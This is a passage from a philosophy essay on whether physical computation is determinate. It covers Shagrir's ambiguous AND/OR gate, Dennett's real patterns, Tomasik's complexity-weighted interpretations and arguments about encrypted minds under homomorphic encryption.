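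Williams (2024), in *It takes two to make a view go right*, praises the book's detail but doubts that it offers the single account it promises. In her view, it applies the new criteria to artefacts and then returns to the mechanistic account for brains. The Brains Blog's *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism?* questions whether we need such criteria. It compares computing with counting. We can count the same object as one pack or fifty-two cards, and we choose whichever count serves our purpose without a theory of which counts are legitimate. Choosing descriptions this way may be enough for neuroscience, but someone who asks whether a machine is suffering usually wants to know more than which description is useful to us.

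Anderson and Piccinini are realists about computation but not eliminativists about consciousness. They think neural computation can explain cognition, but that consciousness probably also involves physical qualities beyond computation. They dismiss illusionism because "at least sometimes, we do have phenomenal experiences". Kersten finds this hasty, because illusionists can accept that consciousness exists in some sense. Someone could accept Anderson and Piccinini's criteria for computation and still reject what they say about experience.

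### One gate, two functions

Even mappings that meet strict conditions can disagree. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. We can call voltages below 2.5 low, those between 2.5 and 5 middle, and those above 5 high. If both inputs are high, the output is high. If both are low, the output is low. In every other case the output is middle. An engineer could treat only high voltages as 1, or she could treat both middle and high voltages as 1:

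| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

With only high voltages as 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. With middle voltages included, it computes OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Their truth tables are:

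| First input | Second input | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both mappings satisfy Chalmers's condition, because under either one the gate would give the right output for every possible input. Both are easy to compute, since translating only requires comparing a voltage with a threshold. The gate is also a working part in a circuit, with the same causes and effects whichever mapping we use. Shagrir credits Mark Sprevak with a simpler version that needs only two voltage levels instead of three ranges. An ordinary AND gate counts as an OR gate if we call the high voltage 0 and the low voltage 1.

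The ambiguity extends from single gates to whole circuits. We must use the same threshold for every gate, so a chain of four such gates computes either four ANDs or four ORs. To vary the operations within a chain, Shagrir adds a second kind of gate, whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. This gate computes AND with either threshold. By alternating the two kinds, he builds a chain that computes AND, AND, AND, AND with one threshold and AND, OR, AND, OR with the other. He argues that an engineer could in principle build far larger circuits this way, each running two different complex programs through the same voltages. He admits he has no proof that this would work for a program complex enough to make a mind.

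Tomasik's essay at Reducing Suffering gives a similar example, in which a machine receives the binary strings 0001 and 0001 and produces 0010. If we read the digits in the usual way, the machine has computed 1 + 1 = 2. If we read them from right to left, they are 8, 8 → 4. If we keep the usual order but swap 0 and 1, they become 1110, 1110 → 1101, or 14, 14 → 13.

Testing the machine on other numbers would narrow down the possibilities, but it would not always leave only one. Suppose the machine adds any two four-digit binary numbers correctly and drops any carry beyond the fourth digit. Swapping 0 and 1 turns every number n into 15 − n. Under the swapped reading, the machine adds its two inputs and then adds 1, again dropping the carry. For example, the inputs 14 and 14 give 14 + 14 + 1 = 29, which becomes 13 after dropping the carry of 16. Both descriptions are correct for every pair of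 inputs, so no test on four-digit inputs could show that the machine was adding rather than adding and then adding 1.

### Can anything choose between the readings?

Matthias Scheutz proposed first fixing a physical theory, such as circuit theory, and then identifying the automaton that captures the system's whole causal structure at that level. For Shagrir's gate, this is the table of low, middle and high voltages. Shagrir agrees that this description is deeper but points out that it entails both the AND description and the OR description. If only the deepest description counted, a person might turn out not to have a mind because some of her neurons had three stable states instead of two.

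Anderson and Piccinini may face the same choice. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online, their book shows that physical computation is determinate. If two voltage ranges that behave differently can't share a label under their information criterion, the criterion excludes both AND and OR and leaves only the three-level table. If the ranges can share a label, the ambiguity between AND and OR remains.

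A more natural suggestion is to look at what the gate is connected to. If outputs above 2.5 volts move a robot's arm and lower ones don't, it seems right to count the middle voltages as 1. Shagrir replies that in another robot, the middle voltages might move the arm a little and the high ones a lot, and then we would have to decide whether a small movement counts as a movement. We could instead define the outputs physically, for instance as the motion of a metal arm, but then no creature with an arm of flesh could run the same program.

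Piccinini argued in 2008 that what a system computes depends on its task, and therefore on how it interacts with things like keyboards and displays, or sense organs and muscle fibres. Shagrir thinks this view has merit but creates a problem. If the surroundings help determine whether a system has a mind, running the right program is not enough to have one. If we count the surroundings as part of the program, we have to label their states too, and the ambiguity returns.

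Hemmo and Shenker give a more general reason for expecting it to return, based on statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that relates the exact state of a system to coarser properties such as its volume. Exact states can be grouped in many ways, and each measuring device responds to only one of these groupings. A computation requires both a physical process and a grouping of states into those we call 0 and those we call 1, and the physics of the process does not single out one grouping. Hemmo and Shenker therefore defend a "multiple-computations theorem". Its modest form is that some systems complex enough to compute run more than one computation during the same physical process, even if we add conditions of the kinds that Chalmers, Piccinini and others propose.

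Hemmo and Shenker argue that the environment doesn't settle which computation a system runs either, because the environment's states can also be grouped in many ways. An electromagnetic interaction might link one property of a laptop with one property of its surroundings, while a gravitational interaction links two others. We would need a further system that responds to one of these links to say which one matters, and the same question would arise about that system. Hemmo and Shenker stop this regress by identifying one physical property of an observer's brain with her mental experience. An eliminativist cannot accept that solution if it relies on phenomenal experience, but she needs a replacement only if exactly one of the computations has to be the real one.

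### Several algorithms, but not all of them

Shagrir's gate computes two functions, but not every function. There are six ways to label low, middle and high voltages with 0 and 1 so that both digits are used. If we use the same labelling for inputs and outputs, two of the six give AND and two give OR. The other two assign one digit to middle voltages and the other to low and high voltages. They don't give a function, because the same pair of input digits sometimes leads to 0 and sometimes to 1. None of the six gives XOR, which yields 1 when exactly one input is 1.

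If every system ran every algorithm, as Putnam's theorem implies, no claim that a system runs a particular algorithm could be false. The multiple-computations theorem implies only that some systems run several algorithms, so it does not force anyone to attribute pain to a rock. Shagrir agrees with Chalmers that very few physical systems run anything complex enough to be a mind. According to the BSPS review of his 2022 book *The Nature of Physical Computation*, he also accepts Chalmers's notion of implementation as a necessary part of any adequate account of physical computation.

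Chalmers is not worried by systems that run several complex programs. He would expect two minds if a powerful computer ran two suitable AI programs at once, and he suggests attributing a mind to a system together with an automaton, not to the system alone. Shagrir finds the consequences harder to accept. His gates could in principle give one machine two minds at once, one seeing a wholly red ball and the other a wholly blue one. He thinks the second mind would be deluded and have no effect on anything, and he takes this to make it less plausible that running the right program is enough for a mind.

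Someone who believes in phenomenal facts must also ask whether the second mind is really there, and no study of the voltages could answer that. An eliminativist doesn't face this question. She can accept that the machine runs both programs, though only relative to some set of conditions on mappings, and then decide whether both matter. If we allow any grouping of states, the rock runs the programs too, and if we allow only the deepest description, the machine may run neither. Physical facts determine whether a system meets a given set of conditions, but philosophers have not yet agreed on which set to use.

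## Dennett's account of patterns as facts

Dennett judged whether a high-level description states a fact by how much it helps someone predict. He developed this test for beliefs and desires. Many philosophers assumed that beliefs must be either real, like viruses, or a mistake, like banshees. Dennett wanted a position in between, which he called mild realism. He noted in a footnote that the test also applies to algorithms.

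### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. From the physical stance, she would trace every electrical signal using the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but the machine has too many parts for it to be practical. From the design stance, she would assume the machine works as designed and work out what the instructions in its program would make it do. From the intentional stance, she would treat it as a rational player that knows where the pieces are and wants to win, and expect it to make the best move available. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

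Predicting from the design stance takes less work than predicting from the physical stance, but it adds a source of error. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring from how it is set, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. That prediction may fail if someone has filled the clock with liquid helium, and then only the physical stance can predict what it will do. The intentional stance carries a further risk, because a chess computer can work as designed and still play badly if the design is poor.

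Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, tries the intentional stance on a lectern. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it will stay put, which it does, but we already knew that it would and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With the chess computer, we can use the stance to learn something about the next move that we had no other practical way of working out.

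### Stripes and noise

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett turned this idea into a criterion. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program that made them printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on across each row to form five black bars, but random noise changed some dots. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern exists in the data if some description is shorter than this dot-by-dot listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing much shorter than the series can specify it.

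One shorter description gives the rule for the bars and then lists the wrong dots. Suppose the rule takes 50 bits and stating how many dots are wrong takes 10. The position of each wrong dot also takes 10 bits, since there are 900 positions and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With 9 wrong dots the total is 150 bits, but with 90 it is 960, which is longer than the full listing. A better method is to number all the possible sets of 90 dots in an agreed order and send only the number of the set that contains the wrong dots. There are about 2⁴¹⁸ such sets, so this takes 418 bits and the total is 478.

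| Wrong dots | Rule and list of positions | Rule and number of the set | Saving with the better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 150 bits | 130 bits | 770 bits |
| 90 (10%) | 960 bits | 478 bits | 422 bits |
| 225 (25%) | 2,310 bits | 785 bits | 115 bits |
| 450 (50%) | 4,560 bits | 955 bits | none |

Two of Dennett's frames have 25 per cent noise. The list of positions does not shorten the description of these frames, but the better method does, so the bars are a real pattern in them. When half the dots are wrong, a dot that should be black is as likely to be white as black, and the rule no longer helps. Dennett accepts that the bars are then not a pattern in the frame, even though the same program printed it. He thinks there is something self-contradictory about a pattern that nobody could detect even in principle.

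A pattern can be real even when people can't see it. If someone rewrote a noisy frame as digits in base 16, most readers would see only a jumble, but the short description would still exist. People also differ in what they notice. Expert chess players can remember a position from a real game at a glance, but do much worse with the same pieces placed at random. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, suggests that people learn about their surroundings in general by extracting such patterns from what they sense.

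An exact copy is often unnecessary. The description "bars with 25 per cent noise" is very short and leaves out which dots are wrong, but someone who used it to bet on further dots from the same program would win about three times in four.

### Gliders that play chess

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It consists of a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on at the next tick. Otherwise it is off. Suppose only three cells are on, side by side in a row. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on, but the end cells have only one each and go off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three each and come on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick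 it becomes a row again.

A glider is a group of five cells that reappears after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. Working out cell by cell where it will be after 4,000 ticks requires updating the grid 4,000 times. Someone who recognises the glider can say at once that it will be 1,000 cells further along. She will be wrong if the glider runs into something on the way, such as an "eater", an arrangement of cells that destroys gliders. Updating the grid cell by cell avoids this error, because the rule for cells has no exceptions.

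Streams of gliders can serve as the tape of a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a machine would need about 10¹³ cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and the pattern would look like a hazy glow from far enough away to see it all. Dennett imagines the machine playing chess against itself. Someone who knew which cells stood for which pieces and moves could predict the next stream of gliders by working out White's best move, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine.

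Her interpretation also works for positions she hasn't seen before. Putnam's mapping doesn't extend to new states of the rock, so it yields no predictions to test or use.

### A laptop and a wall

A laptop running a chess program passes Dennett's test easily. If its opponent leaves a queen undefended, we can predict without measuring any voltages that the laptop will probably take it. In an essay at Reducing Suffering, Tomasik contrasts a dog with a wall. If a model of the dog's brain shows that its thirst signals are active, we can predict that the dog will soon look for its water bowl. If someone interprets the moving molecules of a wall as the same brain with the same thirst signals, we still can't use that interpretation to predict which molecules will move next, or where.

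The interpretation doesn't shorten the description of the wall either. It has to assign a meaning to each molecule's position at each moment, so it is at least as long as a plain list of the positions. According to the Santa Fe Institute, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse has proposed a test of how real a pattern is likely to be, which requires the interpretation itself to be simple. His example of a clearly spurious pattern comes from a brain scan of a dead salmon.

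Very simple algorithms are harder to exclude. While the rock in the sun warms by one degree at each tick, the short rule "even degrees are 0 and odd degrees are 1" correctly predicts the next label. The rock therefore shows the same pattern as the device that flips between two states, although the description "it warms by one degree at each tick" gives the same information and more. Dennett's criterion may imply that rocks run a few trivial programs, but it gives no reason to think they run the algorithms of a dog's brain.

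The test also depends on which data we apply it to. Two chess programs could make the same moves, one by searching ahead and the other by looking up each position in a large table. Dennett made a related point with a second set of frames. He started with blurred bars, then repeatedly picked a strip three dots high at random and gave all three dots the colour of the majority. The bars became sharper, though no step followed the rule "ten black, ten white". He was replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if matching structures exist in the brain. Dennett thought the pattern in a person's behaviour was real whatever produced it. That may be enough for beliefs, but finding out which algorithm a laptop runs requires data from inside it. If describing the laptop as searching four moves ahead lets us shorten a record of its voltages, and describing it as using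 a table does not, the laptop is searching.

### Two patterns and no deeper fact

One set of data can contain several real patterns. Dennett imagines that Jones bets on the next dot using a simple bar pattern and accepts many losses. Brown finds some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but his calculations take much longer. Both make money, and Jones may make more because he can place more bets. Brown can't show that Jones's pattern is an illusion, because Jones would have gone broke betting on an illusion.

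In another of Dennett's examples, Brown and Jones attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella, and both usually predict her behavior well. Brown then predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett argues that even if she does, it doesn't follow that Brown understood her better. Brown has dismissed his own mistakes as noise, such as expecting her to order steak when she ordered lobster, and Jones can dismiss this one in the same way. If they do equally well in the long run, and nothing about their successes shows either of them how to improve, then there is "no deeper fact of the matter" about which of them has described her real beliefs.

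Some interpretations still fail. Jones would have lost the argument if he had needed to say that Ella mistook the bullets in her gun for foil-wrapped chocolates. Dennett also grants that evidence from her brain in the last seconds would support Brown's interpretation. But this evidence comes from a lower stance, and both men had agreed to ignore such details to make prediction easier.

That last reply is less convincing for algorithms, because the dispute is about the details inside the machine. Dennett describes a harder case in a footnote. Two people agree exactly on how a device will behave, but interpret it as two different Turing machines. Both interpretations treat some events as errors, but they disagree about which ones. Dennett asks, "Which Turing machine is it really?" and says there is no answer. More data about the device's behaviour would not settle the matter, because the two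 people already agree about all of it.

Dennett is a realist, in the sense set out earlier, about whether a pattern is present. The bars shorten the description of a frame whether or not anyone has thought of them, and a person who bets on a pattern that isn't there will lose. Which pattern to use depends on someone's purposes, and he says the choice is "up to the observer". Indeterminacy arises only when someone asks which of two equally good patterns is the real one, and he regards it as an objective fact that the two are equally good. He expected such ties to be negligible in practice for human beings, because the more a system does, the fewer interpretations fit it. Similarly, a long coded message is unlikely to have two unrelated solutions.

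Donald Davidson, another philosopher of language and mind, thought rival interpretations of a person were like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett considered this too reassuring, because the two scales never lead to different predictions, whereas Brown and Jones disagreed about whether Ella would live.

### Does the pattern depend on who is looking?

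The length of a description depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the letter X stands for one particular jumble of 900 dots, giving that jumble a very short description. Dennett replies that a language must be able to describe every frame, and that naming all of them would take names of up to 900 bits. A language can still have short descriptions for a few jumbles, but not for many. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames and fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 890 bits, so no language can shorten more than about one frame in a thousand by over ten bits.

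Switching between two general-purpose programming languages also adds at most a fixed number of bits to a description, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Those bits could matter for a frame of 900 dots but would usually be trivial for a long record of a laptop's voltages. A perverse language could still have the wall's whole history built into it. To exclude such a language, we need to start with a reasonable way of describing the wall, as computer scientists do for the waterfall.

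McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that neither compression nor prediction separates real patterns from spurious ones. Any data can be written as any pattern plus a remainder. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in a single set of sea heights, including a bulge at the equator caused by the Earth's rotation and large hills and valleys caused by uneven gravity. McAllister thinks that since the world produced all the data, something in the world must account for every pattern in it. If so, the dog's brain is as real a pattern in the wall as the chess program is in the laptop.

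McAllister argues against compression that other causes can swamp the effects of a real structure, so that a spurious pattern gives the shorter description. But Dennett's criterion concerns which patterns are in the data, not their causes, and he already accepts that enough noise removes the bars. This seems right for computers too. If a laptop's circuits became so unreliable that knowledge of chess no longer helped anyone predict what it did, it would have stopped running the chess program. McAllister also says that a test of prediction needs an arbitrary limit on noise. Dennett requires only that a pattern predict better than chance, which is not arbitrary, and the wall's dog brain does not meet this requirement.

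Other critics suspect that Dennett's position is unstable. In 1971 he sounded like an instrumentalist, someone who treats a theory as a tool for prediction that need not describe anything real. He called the choice of stance "pragmatic" and thought it was misplaced to wonder whether the computer really had beliefs. By 1981 he was discouraging this reading. He said that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective".

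Robert Nozick had raised the case of Martians who could predict the behavior of every particle in a human body and so would not need the intentional stance. The case raises the question of whether people have beliefs only from the point of view of less intelligent observers. Dennett answers that the Martians could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he phoned in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But they would miss the pattern unless they also saw that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. Like Chalmers's condition on implementation, this answer relies on what would have happened in other circumstances. It makes the pattern independent of our limitations, but it doesn't settle whether a belief is anything more than the pattern. Dennett declined to call his view either realism or instrumentalism, because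 he thought it was clearer than either label.

In their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to define real patterns without reference to an observer, relying instead on what physics allows any device to compute. They thought that Dennett's criterion admitted too many patterns and made a pattern's reality depend on how much noise someone would tolerate. On their definition, a real pattern must support predictions beyond the data in which people first found it, and some model must encode information about it more efficiently than a full listing. They measure efficiency by logical depth, roughly the amount of computing needed to produce the data from a nearly shortest description. A pattern is not real if some physically possible device could make the same predictions from another real pattern of lower logical depth.

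McAllister objects that this definition relies on current physics to determine what is real, and that it allows only one real pattern in each set of data. The first objection matters to someone who wants to build a complete account of reality from data alone, but a person asking about a laptop can take physics for granted. The second seems too strong, because the definition excludes a pattern only if a competing pattern has lower depth. If the AND and OR readings of Shagrir's gate are equally deep, neither excludes the other.

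The definition still mentions perspectives. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman explains that anyone who uses a theory is part of the universe and can't fully describe herself within the theory. He also warns that the Game of Life is a misleading model of science. Its gliders appear in only one kind of data, whereas scientists usually accept that something exists when several kinds of measurement point to it. Geologists, for instance, came to accept tectonic plates after finding evidence in rocks, fossils and the magnetism of the ocean floor. The number of plates depends partly on the definition, but everyone agrees about the major ones. A laptop's chess program similarly shows up in its voltages, on its screen and in the games it wins, while the only evidence for the wall's dog brain is the mapping someone made up for it.

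## Tomasik's weighting of interpretations, tested on an encrypted mind

Dennett's test separates a laptop's chess program from a wall's supposed dog brain, but many mappings fall between the simple first case and the contrived second. Tomasik proposes to count every mapping and give the contrived ones very little weight. In an essay at Reducing Suffering, he writes that physics is "real and objective", while computations are fictional and, in a term he takes from Searle, "observer-relative". His only exception is a computation that consists of the equations of physics that the system follows. He also thinks that suffering depends on which computations a system runs, so he needs a way to judge how bad a physical process is when it counts as different computations under different mappings.

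### A weight for every mapping

Tomasik's solution is a weighted average. Let p be a physical system, i an interpretation of it, and c(p,i) the computation that p runs under i. V(c) is the moral value of a computation, which is negative for suffering, and w is the weight of the interpretation. Then:

value(p) = Σ V(c(p,i)) · w(p,i,c)

The sum covers all possible interpretations, and the weights for any one system add up to 1. V is a moral judgement, while w is meant to reflect how plausible the interpretation is. Tomasik lets several factors affect w, including how the system would have behaved given other inputs, but he discusses simplicity the most.

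Tomasik credits the general approach to Paul Almond, a former programmer and computing teacher who published essays about minds on his own website. Almond had suggested measuring how strongly a system seems to run an algorithm by imagining "algorithm detectors", programs that take a description of a physical system and produce an algorithm from it. If a short detector finds an algorithm in a system, we should expect many other detectors to find it too, but if only a very long detector finds it, we should expect few others to. Tomasik read the details of Almond's paper after writing most of his own essay, and found that they had reached much the same idea.

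To measure simplicity, Tomasik suggests Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that does a given job. The program receives a complete description of the physical system and must output the matching states of the computation at each step. If the shortest such program has K bits, the mapping gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Every extra bit therefore halves the weight. The weights fall this steeply because there are up to 2ᴷ programs of length K, and if they fell much more slowly, the many contrived mappings could together outweigh the few simple ones.

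Tomasik gives an example in which simplicity helps to decide whether a machine is receiving rewards or punishments. The machine takes an action three times, receives three binary signals, and keeps taking the action. It then receives three different signals and stops. People can read such signals as ordinary binary numbers or by a common convention, called two's complement, on which numbers beginning with 1 are negative:

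| Signals | As ordinary numbers | In two's complement | What the machine does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011, 0110, 0111 | 3, 6, 7 | 3, 6, 7 | Repeats the action |
| 1111, 1011, 1000 | 15, 11, 8 | −1, −5, −8 | Avoids the action |

If the signals are ordinary numbers, the machine stopped taking an action just as the rewards for it increased, and the interpretation needs extra rules to explain why. If they are in two's complement, the machine avoids actions that brought negative signals. The second interpretation is shorter, so it gets more weight.

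An unlikely interpretation can still supply most of the total. Suppose a system has only two mappings worth considering, one of 20 bits and one of 30. The shorter mapping gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the longer, so the weights are about 0.999 and 0.001. Now suppose that the computation under the shorter mapping is slightly unpleasant, with a value of −1, and that the one under the longer mapping is agony, with a value of −2,000:

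| Mapping | Weight | Value of the computation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 0.99902 | −1 | −1.00 |
| 30 bits | 0.00098 | −2,000 | −1.95 |
| Total | 1 | | −2.95 |

The agony supplies about two thirds of the total, though its weight is only about a thousandth.

### Fifteen bits

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose the 20-bit mapping is so short because the language has a built-in command for one of the mapping's steps. In a language without that command, the same mapping takes 35 bits, while the other mapping still takes 30. The agony now has 32 times the weight of the mild discomfort, and the total changes from −2.95 to about −1,939, even though the physical system is the same.

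Translating between languages takes a fixed number of bits. A few thousand bits hardly affect Dennett's test when the record is long, but they can greatly change Tomasik's weights, which depend on the difference between two lengths, however great both are. A translator of only 1,000 bits allows a weight to change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

Almond saw the difficulty and looked for a language "free from prejudice towards particular applications". He proposed testing two languages directly against each other, without using a third language, any hardware or any physics. He discussed the idea in the comments on *Taking Occam Seriously*, a 2009 post by steven0461, where one reader objected that he really wanted a language in which complicated things have long descriptions, and that such a language replaces one prejudice with another. Even if Almond's test showed that one language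 was better, someone would still have to explain why suffering should depend on program lengths in that language.

### Two defects that Tomasik found

Very simple computations get almost all the weight. Consider an automaton that moves from one state to another whatever its input. Any physical process runs it if we count everything before noon as the first state and everything afterwards as the second. The process would still have run it if the weather or the input had been different. Suppose this mapping takes 20 bits to describe, and the mapping that finds a person's thoughts in her brain takes 1,020. The automaton then gets about 10³⁰¹ times the weight of the person, so her pain must be that many times as bad as anything in the automaton to count equally.

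Tomasik suggests that such simple computations might have so little value that they don't dominate. He also considers accepting that they do, which would support his other arguments that suffering in fundamental physics may outweigh all other suffering. Giving all very simple computations a value of exactly zero would keep them from dominating, but it would require a sharp line between simple and complex computations, which the weights were supposed to make unnecessary.

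The other defect appears when Tomasik tries to derive the weights from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. He pretends that some computation c, under interpretation i, generated the physical system p, and asks how probable c and i are given p:

P(c,i | p) ∝ P(p | c,i) · P(c,i)

The last term favours simple computations and interpretations, while the term before it favours those that predict the physical details. If any voltage below 0.5 counts as 0 and any other as 1, knowing that a wire carries a 0 doesn't tell us its exact voltage, so a description in terms of 0s and 1s always loses some predictive accuracy.

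Over time, this loss becomes decisive. Suppose a chess program leaves three bits of uncertainty about each voltage reading, while the laws of physics leave none but take 2,000 more bits to state. The chess program is more probable until about the 667th reading. After 1,000 readings, the laws of physics are more probable by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Tomasik concludes that with enough data the method may return the true laws of physics. He calls that a reasonable answer to what the system is computing, but it doesn't help a functionalist, who wants a higher-level description than the movements of particles.

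### A mind that hides itself

Weights do avoid the need for a complexity cutoff beyond which a mind no longer exists. In the comments on steven0461's post, a reader called SilasBarta argued that if a mapping has to be as complex as the algorithm it finds, the mapping is really the algorithm and the wall's molecules are background noise. Almond asked whether a mind that a 10²¹-bit program could find would cease to exist if finding it took one more bit. SilasBarta compared using such a mapping to buying a computer and having to check every answer by hand. Almond replied that he would want his money back long before the checking took as much work as the computing, so nothing special happens when the mapping becomes as long as the algorithm.

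He then described a mind in a virtual world that gradually encrypts itself, becoming slightly harder to recognise at each step. He could find no step at which it would stop existing, and preferred to say that its "measure" keeps shrinking. Another reader asked whether the mind, if it gave its key to a few friends, would exist more for them than for everyone else.

That same year, the cryptographer Craig Gentry found a way to build something close to Almond's hidden mind. As Aaronson explains in *My long, complexity-theoretic journey*, Gentry proposed a fully homomorphic encryption scheme, which lets a computer perform any computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. The scheme relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

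*Certified Everlasting Secure Collusion-Resistant Functional Encryption, and More* (2023) formally defines the four procedures in such a scheme. The first generates a public key and a secret key, and the second uses the public key to encrypt data. The third, evaluation, takes the encrypted data and a program and produces an encrypted result. The fourth uses the secret key to decrypt that result, which is the same as if the program had run on the original data. In a compact scheme, the encrypted result stays within a fixed size limit, however large the computation was. The key holder can therefore read the answer without repeating the computation, which interpreting the waterfall's chess moves would require.

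Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, give a simplified version that anyone can check by hand. The secret key is a prime number, say 7. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, add any multiple of 7 to it, and to decrypt a number, take the remainder after dividing by 7. So 22 can stand for 1 and 14 for 0. Someone who doesn't know the key can compute "1 AND 0" by multiplying the two:

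22 × 14 = 308, and 308 = 44 × 7 + 0

The remainder is 0, which is correct. To compute NOT, she subtracts the number from 1. This gives 1 − 22 = −21, which is a multiple of 7, so it stands for 0. She can build any program from such operations. This version isn't secure, because every encryption of 0 is a multiple of the key, but in a secure scheme she would have no practical way to find out what she had computed.

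### From a nearby key to no key

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses this kind of encryption to raise a problem for the view that a mind is a computational process. He credits the thought experiment to his former student Andy Drucker. In it, a computer runs an encrypted simulation of your brain, and the only copy of the key is in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer seems to be turning random strings into other random strings. Aaronson asks whether it is still producing your consciousness.

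Aaronson introduced the talk as entertainment, and he doesn't answer the question directly. He explores the idea that a conscious system must continually amplify microscopic events into permanent large-scale records, through a process that nobody can copy or cleanly separate from the rest of the system. On that view, a brain simulation on an ordinary digital computer might not be conscious even without encryption.

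In October 2025, the researcher Jessica Taylor turned the thought experiment into an argument of eleven steps. The ones that matter most here are:

- **Step 2:** There are facts about the states of minds, in particular about what they believe.
- **Step 4:** Each possible physical state of the universe goes with exactly one state of the minds in it.
- **Step 5:** A digital computer can be conscious.
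- **Step 6:** Fully homomorphic encryption is possible, and no physical process can break it in a reasonable time.
- **Step 7:** A conscious simulation is still conscious after encryption if the key is nearby.
- **Step 8:** Moving the key further away makes no difference.
- **Step 9:** Destroying the distant key makes no difference either.
- **Step 10:** An encrypted mind can therefore know things that nobody could efficiently work out from the physical state of the universe.

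Taylor supports step 7 by imagining a company that uses brain emulations as workers. The company encrypts them and decrypts only their finished work, hoping that no one will experience doing it. That work might include papers about consciousness, and Taylor doubts that encryption could remove the experience but leave the papers. For step 8, she imagines moving the key one centimetre at a time until it is a light year away, and asks which centimetre could have mattered. For step 9, she appeals to locality. If your consciousness depended on a key a light year away, destroying the key would end your consciousness without changing anything around you. If someone later guessed the key, your consciousness would presumably have to come back.

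A commenter on *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, an earlier online discussion of Aaronson's talk, defends a similar conclusion with an office story. Two encrypted workers of the same design are each trying to prove that they are conscious. The first succeeds, but Bob gets water on the second worker's key in the bathroom, so nobody can read its answer. His colleague Debra doubts that this accident could have made the second worker unconscious. Bob and Debra agree that it has lost only the ability to prove it is conscious.

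By "efficiently", Taylor means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, on the best computer that physics allows. She then asks whether someone who knew all of reality, including anything that physics leaves out, could work out the encrypted mind's state efficiently. She sees three possibilities:

- Nobody could, even with all that knowledge, so "mind exceeds reality".
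- Reality can compute more powerfully than physics can. Similarly, if creatures in the Game of Life encrypted their messages, we might be able to break the code with a quantum computer that they couldn't build.
- Reality contains information that physics leaves out, perhaps about higher-level patterns, and this is enough to read the mind.

Taylor finds the first possibility the least intuitive, though not clearly wrong. She tentatively accepts that one of the other two is true, and either would make strict physicalism false.

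Nobody has proved step 6, but recent evidence supports it. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a research version of Anthropic's Claude model found a new quantum attack on two lattice-based encryption standards. The attack is not a practical threat because it requires vastly more steps than there are atoms in the universe. Three other papers released with the attack support the security of lattice-based encryption. The standards aren't homomorphic schemes, but they rely on the same family of problems.

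### Where an eliminativist leaves the argument

Taylor says that eliminativists, especially eliminative physicalists, will reject step 2. That is true of philosophers such as Paul Churchland, who doubt that there are beliefs at all, but not of Dennett or Frankish. Taylor says she is mainly concerned with beliefs, such as her belief that there is a wall behind her, and she deliberately sets aside the felt qualities of colours. Dennett denies those qualities but accepts that there are beliefs. He and Frankish need beliefs, because they explain the illusion of qualia partly by what people believe about their own experience. They can replace "conscious" with "has beliefs about its surroundings and itself" throughout the argument and continue past step 2.

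Tomasik is more likely to reject step 4. If every physical system runs many computations with different weights, no physical state corresponds to exactly one state of the minds in it. The encrypted computer runs your brain under one mapping, meaningless arithmetic under another, and the two-state automaton under a third. Taylor grants in the comments that a basic indeterminacy of this kind might undermine the step, though she suspects the argument could be restated for a range of possible mappings.

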